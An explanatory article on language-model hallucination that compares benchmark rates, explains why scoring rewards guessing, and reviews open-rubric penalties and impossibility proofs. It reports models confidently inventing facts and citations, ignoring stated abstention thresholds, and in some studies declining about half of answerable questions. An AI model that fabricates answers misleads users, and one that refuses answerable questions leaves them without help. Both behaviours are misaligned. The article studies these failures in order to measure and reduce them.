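Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra's accuracy was four points higher. Astra's net score was 44 at the "high" setting and 43 at the next one up. If we assume it was also about 43 at maximum effort, Astra got roughly 62% of answers right and 19% wrong, while Sol got roughly 58% right and 39% wrong.

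The table shows the same calculation for seven results. Its last column ignores partially correct answers, so it slightly overstates the error rate among attempts.

| Model | Test version | Correct | Wrong | Net score | Omniscience hallucination rate | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | original | 36% | 31% | 5 | 48% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | original | 53% | 40% | 13 | 88% | 43% |
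| Gemini 3.1 Pro | original | 55% | 22% | 33 | 49% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (estimate) | original | 58% | 39% | 20 | 92% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Astra (estimate) | original | 62% | 19% | 43 | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 54 | 11% | 7% |

About three quarters of Fable 5.1's answers are right, even though its hallucination rate is 69%, because that rate is calculated only over the 32 questions in 100 that it didn't get right. GPT-6 Astra's rate is 18 points lower, yet the two models are wrong about equally often when they answer.

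Gemini 4 Carbon gives about nine fewer right answers per 100 questions than Fable 5.1, but also about 17 fewer wrong ones. That is a very good trade-off for a user who can look up whatever the model leaves unanswered.

### Why one model can have rates of 4.2% and 51%

Two hallucination rates published for GPT-6 Astra within a week of each other, 51% and 4.2%, differ by a factor of twelve. Part of the gap comes from the denominator, since the 51% becomes about 19% when calculated as a share of all questions. That is still more than four times 4.2%.

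Most of the rest probably comes from differences in the questions. Artificial Analysis chooses specialist questions that are hard for models, which must answer from memory. OpenAI's benchmark, if it is the one on capabilities, requires no specialist knowledge, only that the model describe its own tools and abilities accurately. The gap might still have been wide if OpenAI had used ordinary factual questions. Its gpt-5-thinking got 40% of SimpleQA questions wrong without web access, but only 4.8% of its responses to typical ChatGPT prompts contained a major error when it could search. This eightfold difference comes from easier questions, web access and counting only major errors.

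Reasoning effort, or how much a model works through a problem before answering, seems to matter less. The 51% is for maximum effort, while OpenAI's table gives each model's best result at any setting. But Astra's net score on AA-Omniscience differed by only a point between two of the highest settings, so effort is unlikely to explain much of the twelvefold gap. Effort may matter more at the low settings people use for quick replies, where OpenAI saw the largest improvement on flagged conversations.

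Neither figure estimates how often Astra misleads an ordinary user, but Astra did better than Sol on both tests. The rate on OpenAI's benchmark fell by two thirds, and the share of AA-Omniscience questions answered wrongly fell by about half. Astra also did better on the flagged conversations. Because the three tests have different weaknesses, together they are better evidence of progress than any one alone, but none shows how much Astra has improved in everyday use.

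### Low rates without much knowledge

The lowest Omniscience hallucination rate on the September 2026 leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which is not one of the leading models. It has only about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. A 1% rate means that it answered at most 1% of all questions wrongly. The leaderboard summary doesn't include its accuracy, but Jackson and colleagues found that small models generally know much less than large ones. If MiniCPM5-1B got 5% of the questions right, for instance, it must have abstained on about 94%, which would make it of little use even though it rarely gives wrong answers.

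Gemini 4 Argon, with a rate of 4% on version 1.1, is a more useful model, but its rate also comes partly from abstaining. Three other models have the highest net scores on that leaderboard, and the lowest of the three is 46, so Argon's score is at most 46. By the formula above, its accuracy is then at most 48%, which is 20 points below Fable 5.1's. Argon gives a wrong answer to no more than about 4% of the questions, but it fails to give a fully correct answer to at least half of all the questions. A buyer who compared only hallucination rates would think Argon 17 times as reliable as Fable 5.1 and would not notice how many more questions it leaves unanswered.

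### Releases that got worse

Hallucination rates do not fall with every release. GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5 on both of OpenAI's measures in the December 2025 figures. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, also had a higher rate than Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience rose 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when it was uncertain, although its net score rose seven points.

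The changes in the rate and the net score together show that the rate did not rise only because the denominator shrank. Opus 5 evidently gave more right answers than Opus 4.8 and also more wrong ones. If Opus 4.8 got 50% of the questions right, its rate of 36% means that it got 18% wrong, for a net score of 32. Opus 5 would then need a score of 39, which at a rate of 50% means about 59% right and 20% wrong. Opus 5 also comes out with more wrong answers from other starting points, unless Opus 4.8 got more than about 75% right, which no model has done. Whether Opus 5 was an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the benefit of a right one.

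In other cases the rate rises even though the model makes fewer mistakes. When AA-Omniscience launched, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of around 80%. Less than a year later, GPT-5.6 Sol's was 92%. But GPT-5 got no more than 39% of the questions right, so it must have got about half of them wrong, while Sol got an estimated 39% wrong. OpenAI's models had learned a good deal, but until Astra they still guessed at nearly everything they didn't know.

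### Which improvements are well supported

The strongest evidence of progress comes from the original AA-Omniscience test, because an outside firm ran it on both old and new models. Between November 2025 and September 2026, the highest accuracy rose by 28 points and the highest net score by about 39, too much to be explained by noise of a few points. Developers might have trained their models on the published questions, but nine tenths of the test was private. They might also have trained their models to abstain on similar questions, which would improve scores on this test more than it helped ordinary users. Abstaining can't raise accuracy, however, so at least the gain in accuracy reflects greater knowledge.

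Wrong answers have fallen more slowly than right answers have risen. Claude 4.1 Opus, the first leader, got 31% of the questions wrong. Ten months later, on the same test, Fable 5.1 got 24% wrong and GPT-6 Astra about 19%, although both answered far more questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon's 5% is a much larger drop. It comes from a different set of questions, but the change of test is unlikely to explain the drop, because those questions are harder for most models.

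None of these results gives a current error rate for everyday use. OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT-like prompts come closest, and they support a large improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking and a modest one from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. The test changed between the two comparisons, so multiplying the reductions together wouldn't give a reliable total. Astra's 4.2% doesn't belong in the same series.

Some of the progress required no additional knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both answered between 53% and 56% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly, but the share answered wrongly fell from about 40% to 22%. The newer model declined to answer many of the questions on which the older one had guessed.

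## Why do models guess, and would different scoring stop them?

The best-known explanation of why language models guess comes from Kalai and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in April 2026. They argue that models start to produce falsehoods in pretraining, when they learn to predict text, and that later training fails to remove the falsehoods because most tests give a lucky guess more credit than an admission of ignorance. The argument about pretraining rests on a theorem. The argument about later training rests on simple arithmetic and on a claim about what developers optimize for, which is harder to prove. Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers and telling the model how large the penalty is.

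### Errors from error-free text

Pretraining produces a base model, which developers later turn into a chatbot. A base model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text and writes by sampling from those probabilities. Real training text contains falsehoods, and models repeat some of them. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text has no errors, to show that the model would still make errors.

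Their proof compares writing with a task that looks easier, judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements come from the training text, so they are all valid, and the other half come at random from a list of M plausible falsehoods. Any base model can take this quiz. It calls a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/M, and invalid otherwise. The theorem relates its mistakes on the quiz to the falsehoods it writes:

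generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements / M) − δ

The last two terms are usually small, because there are far more ways to be wrong than right (each person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates), and because δ measures a kind of miscalibration that pretraining tends to remove. So a base model produces errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges statements on the quiz.

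The factor of two comes from the quiz's even split. If the model gives a falsehood a probability above 1/M, it wrongly calls it valid. That falsehood makes up only 1/(2M) of the quiz, but the model writes it more than 1/M of the time, which is more than twice its share of the quiz. The model can also give valid statements too little probability, and so wrongly call them false. If these statements make up 10% of the training text, they are 5% of the quiz. A calibrated model also puts 10% of its total probability on statements below the cut-off. Valid statements are too few to account for much of that 10%, so nearly all of it goes to falsehoods.

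Birthdays illustrate this because no pattern connects a person to a date. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the argument, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The prediction relies on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, that the share of items seen once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. The result holds even if the model memorizes every birthday it read, including those it read only once, because the errors come from people whose birthdays it never saw. It produces dates for them because the text it imitates usually gives one.

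The full theorem subtracts a term that shrinks only slowly as the number of training examples grows, so the guaranteed error rate can be well below the share of once-seen facts. When that share is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the share of once-seen facts, so the bound can't be much higher for facts of this kind.

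Calibration in this theorem refers to the probabilities a model gives to text, not the confidence it states to a user. It requires only that the statements above the cut-off have the same total probability under the model as in the training text, and δ is the difference between the two totals. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, if a model gave these statements too little total probability, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions.

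The bound depends heavily on the assumption that the model is calibrated. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but this doesn't contradict the theorem. Such a model is so badly miscalibrated that δ is close to 1 and the bound drops to zero or below. Chatbots are also less calibrated than base models. OpenAI's preprint reproduces a chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and noticeably less calibrated afterwards. The theorem therefore explains where errors come from, but sets no minimum error rate for a finished product.

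Besides facts without a pattern, errors can arise because a model is too simple for its task. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the previous two, so they could not determine whether "was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind". Such a model must be wrong at least half the time on an even mixture of sentences about women and men. Better models fix errors of this kind. For example, the older DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three when counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counted them correctly by spelling the word out. However, no improvement in design would supply a birthday missing from a model's training text.

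### How a penalty sets a threshold

After pretraining, a developer could teach the model to say "I don't know" when it has no basis for an answer. Ordinary test scoring discourages this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Even a random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

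Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points. Answering is worth p − L(1 − p) on average, which is more than zero only if

p > L/(1 + L)

To get the best score, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above a threshold t and abstain otherwise. A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%.

OpenAI's preprint proposes open rubrics, meaning test questions that tell the model how wrong answers and abstentions will be scored. It argues that adding a penalty is not enough, because a model that doesn't know the penalty can't know how cautious to be. A model that answers whenever it is 60% sure does well at a penalty of 1 and badly at 9. With an open rubric, a single model could do well at every penalty by adjusting how readily it answers. Some human exams work this way, including India's JEE, and the American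 SAT did in earlier years.

The preprint also argues that new hallucination tests would do little good while the tests that developers care about most still reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks it surveyed, including GPQA for science questions and SWE-bench for programming, nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale could rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

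### Four models and a rule for withholding answers

The *Nature* paper tests the argument on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the published code, the four models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the queries cost about $2,800 in total. Each model answered first with no scoring rule in the prompt (a closed rubric), then with the rule stated (an open rubric) for wrong-answer penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The open rubrics expressed the penalty as credit for abstaining. At the 75% threshold, for instance, a right answer earned 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, which is equivalent to a penalty of 3 on a different scale.

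Kalai and colleagues also tried to reduce hallucinations by asking the model each question twice and having it judge whether its two answers agreed. The system gave the first answer if they agreed and otherwise replied "I don't know". This rule would have withheld DeepSeek-V3's answers about Kalai's birthday. Told to respond only if it knew the date, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

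Horokh and Rizzo (2026) report in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, that the rule made the models abstain more and hallucinate less. It also made them less accurate, which lowered their scores under ordinary scoring, but it raised their scores under open rubrics.

The reason is that the rule withholds some answers that would have been right, and accuracy gives no credit for avoiding wrong ones. Once wrong answers carry a penalty, avoiding them improves the score. When two attempts at a question with only one right answer disagree, at most one can be right, so on average the first is right no more than half the time. Withholding the first answer should therefore help, or at least do no harm, at any penalty of 1 or more.

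Suppose a model gets 50 questions in 100 right and 50 wrong, and that its two attempts disagree on 30 of them, where the first attempt was right 10 times and wrong 20 times. With the rule, it gets 40 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 30. The scores of this imaginary model are:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score without the rule | Score with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 50 | 40 |
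| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | −100 | −50 |
| 9 | −400 | −230 |

A developer who ranked systems by accuracy would reject the rule, although it removes two wrong answers for every right one it removes. Asking again does not catch the 30 remaining errors, because the model made them both times.

The real models did badly at the higher penalties as well. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the rule all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 (Moon, 2026, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*). A program that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored zero, higher than any of them. At a penalty of 3, a score below zero means that a model gave fewer than three right answers for each wrong one, even though its instructions were to answer only when at least 75% sure.

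SimpleQA makes this look somewhat worse than it is, because its questions are deliberately hard and it would probably mark about 4% of a perfect model's answers wrong. Such a model would score 60 instead of 100 at a penalty of 9, and zero at a penalty of 24. A test with this many faults can't be used to check whether a model follows a threshold of 96% or higher, which many uses would require.

Newer models would probably do better. The table applies the same penalties to four AA-Omniscience results from the previous section, using the rounded shares of right and wrong answers.

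| Model | Correct | Wrong | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 40% | 53 | 13 | −67 | −307 |
| GPT-6 Astra (estimate) | 62% | 19% | 62 | 43 | 5 | −109 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (version 1.1) | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (version 1.1) | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 44 | 14 |

Gemini 3 Pro, the only one of these models that was also in the *Nature* experiment, scores far below zero at a penalty of 3. Astra and Fable 5.1 score close enough to zero at that penalty that rounding could account for the difference. At a penalty of 9, only Gemini 4 Carbon of the four would score higher than a model that always abstained. The prompt said that admitting ignorance was better than being wrong, but it did not include these penalties, so an open rubric might have changed the models' answers. Fable 5.1 ranks first with no penalty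 for wrong answers but last among the three newer models at a penalty of 9, so the choice of penalty can't be left to convention.

### Do models follow a stated penalty?

Other researchers have found that models respond weakly to penalties in a prompt. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical and graduate-level science questions, with an explicit "I don't know" option and penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The paper describes the models as "penalty-blind". *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same on three sets of questions, ranging from school mathematics to the very hard Humanity's Last Exam. The models kept answering almost everything, even when penalties were high enough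 that they should have abstained widely.

The four models in the *Nature* experiment did at least move in the right direction. The difference may come partly from the prompt's wording. Moon tested this on 12 versions of four small open models, using the *Nature* paper's prompt with and without an extra line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The mention of abstaining affected the models' behavior, but the tested increase in the threshold did not make them abstain appreciably more. At the 75% threshold, the extra line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold.

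A model might fail to follow a threshold because it can't estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. To check this, Moon gave each model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the scoring rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two other open models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, reached 0.46 and 0.31, but their abstention rates hardly changed with the threshold when they had to judge their own answers. So better estimates of its own reliability would not be enough to make a model of this kind follow an open rubric. These results may not apply to the leading models, though, because the models tested had only 3 to 32 billion parameters, and in three families Moon found that the larger model responded more.

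The internal activity of small models also suggests that they can go wrong in deciding whether to answer, separately from any error in what they know. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open models on questions that had no answer or lacked the necessary information. The models' internal activity distinguished these from answerable questions fairly well, yet on average the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Components in earlier layers pushed towards giving an answer, and those in later layers pushed against it, often too weakly to change the outcome.

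Training can change this behaviour, as the scoring argument predicts, but the results so far are fragile. Moon trained a small model, OLMo 3, to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. When the prompt then set a looser threshold of 30%, the model answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 50%. A second version, trained at four thresholds, behaved more sensibly and scored better than always abstaining at 40% and 60%, thresholds it had not seen in training. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made it answer 93% of the questions at a threshold of 75%, up from about 5%.

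Mohamadi and colleagues' training results count against the idea that one model can serve every threshold. According to Moon, a single model that they trained to read the penalty from the prompt responded only weakly to it. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better. If that holds for larger models, a company might need one model that guesses less for medical questions and another that guesses more for pub quizzes, instead of a single model that adjusts to instructions.

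### Objections to open rubrics

People who use a chatbot rarely say how much a mistake would matter to them. According to the preprint, a developer can instead put the threshold in the system message, the standing instructions given to the model. The proposal is mainly meant to change what tests reward, though. It is still unclear whether a model trained with stated penalties would also become more careful when a prompt states none. The *Nature* experiment doesn't settle this, because it changed the prompts but not the models.

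The harm from a wrong answer also varies by question, and even between two people who ask the same question. Horokh and Rizzo give the example of a birthday, which is usually trivia but can matter a great deal if a hospital uses it to confirm which patient should get a treatment. OpenAI's preprint concedes that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but calls this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. It argues that grading is fair even with an arbitrary threshold, as long as the model is told what it is. This is a reasonable defence of open rubrics as a test, but someone deploying a model still has to work out how much harm a mistake would do.

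Another risk is that models will abstain too much. Robertson and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b declined to answer 56% of their questions, and GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 about half. Abstaining clearly reduced hallucinations in that test. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each matched the reference descriptions in 39% of responses, but Llama, which abstained more often, hallucinated in 30% of its responses and Gemma in 59%. A penalty for wrong answers does not by itself favour the model that abstains more, since a right answer still earns a point and a model that withholds answers it is sure of scores lower than one that gives them. But with a confidence threshold of 90%, a model that follows the rule perfectly will withhold many answers that are 80% likely to be right. Some users would rather have those answers, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that a model that abstains should at least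 say where to look.

Users may not reward honesty either. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many people preferred a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance. A developer that wants to keep such users has a reason to let its model guess, however benchmarks are scored. This is probably the most serious weakness in the proposal, which treats test scores as the main incentive even though people can choose which chatbot to use.

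### Tests that already penalize wrong answers

The net score on AA-Omniscience is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, and Horokh and Rizzo report that Anthropic used an evaluation with the same scoring in 2026. Guessing fell sharply between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, after AA-Omniscience launched, which fits the argument that scoring affects behaviour. But guessing also fell sharply between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, before AA-Omniscience existed, so developers evidently had other reasons to reduce it.

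A penalty of 1 is mild, though, because giving any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right still raises a model's expected score. This may be why Claude Opus 5 could get more questions wrong than its predecessor and still have a higher net score. A 50% threshold is far too low for someone who wants to act on answers without checking them.

Other tests penalize hallucinations without rewarding abstention. The legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, but submitting nothing presumably earns no credit either. The best strategy for maximizing the score is therefore still to submit a document, even if it may contain a hallucination.

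### Is hallucination inevitable?

OpenAI says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Several mathematical proofs appear to contradict this. The best known, in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), uses diagonalization, the method Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers.

The idea is to list all the models in some collection, number the possible questions, and choose the right answers so that every model gets at least one wrong. The right answer to question 1 is something other than what model 1 says, the right answer to question 2 is something other than what model 2 says, and so on. If the right answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong infinitely often. Xu and colleagues extend the result to any model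 that a computer can run. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the construction and concludes that neither size nor training can remove the problem.

The proof is sound, but it shows only that such questions exist, not how often anyone would ask one. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) illustrates this by noting that computers are useful even though there are infinitely many mathematical functions that no computer can calculate. The proof also counts any reply other than the designated right answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know", which asserts nothing false about the question.

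OpenAI's preprint offers a simple counterexample, a system that never hallucinates because it uses a calculator and a database of fixed questions and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Vempala, one of the preprint's authors, said in a talk in December 2025 that training after the base-model stage could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. Neither claim implies that a system could answer every question correctly. OpenAI says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions can't be answered.

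In a standard theory of arithmetic, some statements can be proved, some can be disproved, and others can be neither proved nor disproved. Imamura shows that no program can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, even if it may reply "I don't know" to the rest. A program that never errs must therefore also abstain on some statements that can be proved or disproved. In simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a program can in principle settle every statement.

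According to a related theorem by Bastounis and colleagues, summarized in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), any system that reasons consistently and always answers must be wrong infinitely often on certain kinds of problem, including some in basic arithmetic. Such a system can avoid these errors only if it is able to give up on a problem. The paper doesn't apply the theorem directly to current language models, since nobody has shown that they reason consistently in the required sense.

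These results are compatible with OpenAI's position. A system that must answer every question will sometimes be wrong, but it can avoid errors if it is allowed to leave some unanswered. The theorems don't show how many questions it would have to leave unanswered in medicine or law, or whether Gemini 4 Carbon, which gets about 5% of AA-Omniscience questions wrong, could get that down to 1% without withholding most of its answers.

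## Which errors persist when the average rate falls?

Suppose a company's staff ask a chatbot 1,000 questions a month. Of these, 950 are routine, and the chatbot gets 8% of them wrong. The other 50 are hard, and it gets 60% of them wrong. That makes 76 + 30 = 106 wrong answers, an error rate of 10.6%. A new version gets only 2% of the routine questions wrong but does no better on the hard ones, so the total falls to 19 + 30 = 49, or 4.9%. The error rate has fallen by more than half, but an employee who asks only hard questions will see no improvement. Hard questions now account for 61% of the errors, up from 28%.

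Real models usually improve on hard questions too, but not always as fast as on easy ones. Errors have been especially common in long conversations on specialist subjects, on questions that have no good answer, in reasoning from weak evidence, and in agents' reports on their own work.

### Long conversations on specialist subjects

By the end of 2025, leading models had nearly reached the best possible scores on some of the older factual tests. With web search, GPT-5-thinking answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, which is about the highest score possible given the errors in that test. On LongFact, which tests long answers about well-documented subjects, the GPT-5 family had hallucination rates of around 1% even without search. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites both results as a reason for building a harder test.

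HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question is whether a witness may testify that, the night before an alleged assault, the defendant spoke of going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The tested model gives three answers, and after each of the first two, another language model writes a natural follow-up question based on the conversation. The prompts include an instruction to cite a source for factual claims.

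A judge model then looks up the citations, reading whole web pages and PDFs where necessary. It checks whether the source exists and the model has described it correctly, and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model claimed that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA. The paper is real and on the right subject, but it says that the answers should not change over time, so a reader would have to read it to discover the mistake.

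Programming answers seldom cite sources, so the judge checks them for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist. The rate is the share of responses that contain at least one. The table shows the results for the two strongest models, with and without search.

| HalluHard hallucination rate | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
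| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped a great deal on research and medicine, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it on law, as did Opus 4.5 on programming.

Search was much better at eliminating bad references than at making models report their sources correctly. On research questions, it cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a missing or misdescribed source from 38.6% to 7.0%. The share of claims that their source did not support, which includes those with bad references, fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Subtracting the first share from the second gives how often the model cited a real source that did not support its claim. For Opus 4.5, this fell from about 45% to 23%. For GPT-5.2, it barely changed,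 from about 47% to 46%, even though search cut bad references from 28.1% to 6.4%.

The errors that remain are also harder to catch. When GPT-5.2 worked without search, checking only that each source existed and matched its description would have caught 37% of its failed research claims. When it used search, the same check would have caught only 12%.

Fan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. Many research papers are available mainly in that format. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often than Opus 4.5, which relied more on encyclopedias, and this probably explains some of the difference between them. If so, the same model might do much better if it could read the whole paper.

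These rates measure how often the cited source fails to support a claim, and such a claim can still be true. A patient who asks whether a drug is safe may care more about whether the answer is true than about its citation. The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduates checked about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge agreed with them on 88% of its verdicts about source support, and they agreed with each other on 92.5%. Errors of that size could shift the rates by several points, but they are unlikely to account for most of a rate of 30% or 50%.

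Hallucination rates also change over the course of a conversation. On law, research and medicine, they tended to rise from one answer to the next, partly because each new answer builds on the previous ones. An early mistake can persist once it is in the text the model is working from, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer turned up again later. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation. Fan and colleagues observed that users' requests there tend to start broad ("build X") and narrow to fixing a particular function, which gives the model less opportunity to invent things.

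Newer models did better on HalluHard, but the improvement varied by subject. Without search, the average rate fell 17%, from 64.8% for GPT-5 Thinking to 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The rate fell 29% on law but only 12% on medical guidelines. On OpenAI's own test of ChatGPT-like conversations, GPT-5.2 made 27% fewer false claims than GPT-5. The two tests differ in more than difficulty, but the comparison fits the idea that error rates fall more slowly on hard questions. The HalluHard paper dates from February 2026, so it doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models.

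### Questions that have no good answer

Some questions are faulty. "What year did the war end?" is ambiguous. "A train leaves at noon at 60 miles an hour; when does it arrive?" leaves out the distance. "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" has a false premise, since he won only one. A good response asks for the missing information or points out the mistake, and researchers generally count either as an abstention.

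*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions of this sort, including some whose answers nobody knows and some that rest on outdated information. In tests of 20 of the best models at the time, larger models were hardly any better at abstaining.

Questions about invented things are easier to grade, because any information a model gives about them is a hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025) used made-up animals, plants and medicines, including an animal called "Penapis lusitanica". In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built a set of 62,411 invented terms and names. To make a term, they replaced part of a real one, such as "nuclear chemistry", with another word or a blend of two words, which gave "entermolecule chemistry". To name an event, they joined a common pattern to a less common name, as in "Battle for Wagner". They discarded anything that appeared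 in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

Models often recognized that a term was invented when asked whether it existed, but explained the same term when asked a question that assumed it was real. The table gives the share of responses about invented terms in which a model failed to abstain.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where was it discovered? |
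|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 33% | 21% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% | 31% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly ever said that an invented term existed, but when asked what one meant, it gave an explanation about a third of the time. People who come across an unfamiliar term are more likely to ask what it means than whether it exists, so the second rate is probably closer to ordinary use. For invented events, places and creative works, however, the model failed to abstain about 29% of the time on both questions.

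Some of the invented terms, such as "levamisole dermatitis", are not obviously meaningless. Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor might reasonably take the term to mean skin inflammation caused by the drug. If a model gave this explanation, it would count as a hallucination. Jung and Gonen acknowledge that some of their concepts may exist even though they don't appear in the collection of text. This makes the hallucination rates for questions about meaning somewhat too high, but it doesn't justify supplying a date and place of discovery.

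Neither size nor specialist training reliably helped. In the Qwen 3 family, the 14-billion-parameter model gave a location for invented events and other named things 16% of the time, while the 32-billion-parameter model did so 43% of the time. Jung and Gonen found that SaulLM, a model trained for legal work, failed to abstain on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for a general model. MedGemma, a medical model, failed to abstain much less often than its general counterpart (47% compared with 90%). A buyer therefore can't assume that a specialized model is better at abstaining from questions in its field that it can't answer.

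A low rate can also result from general caution. Llama 3.1 8B had one of the best records on invented concepts, but it also abstained unusually often on common, real ones. Abstentions may also contain hallucinations. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions closely and found that 23 went on to make specific claims about a related subject. Eleven of those 23 contained something false or nonexistent, which a test that counts every abstention as harmless would miss.

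Few people ask about invented concepts, but Jung and Gonen argue that they can stand in for rare but real ones, which come up often in medicine and law and are much harder to grade. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated strongly with those on rare concepts (0.755) and only weakly with those on common ones (0.322).

Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about fabricated artworks and research papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models abstained more often on the fabricated items and guessed more often about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a real but little-known painting leaves enough traces in a model's training text to prompt a guess, while a fabricated one leaves none.

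The two findings can both be true. A correlation shows that models that abstain more on invented things also abstain more on rare things, but not that they abstain equally on both. A model could abstain on 90% of invented names and only 50% of obscure real ones and still fit the correlation. Tests with invented names are therefore useful for comparing models, but they may underestimate how often a model guesses about an obscure disease or court case.

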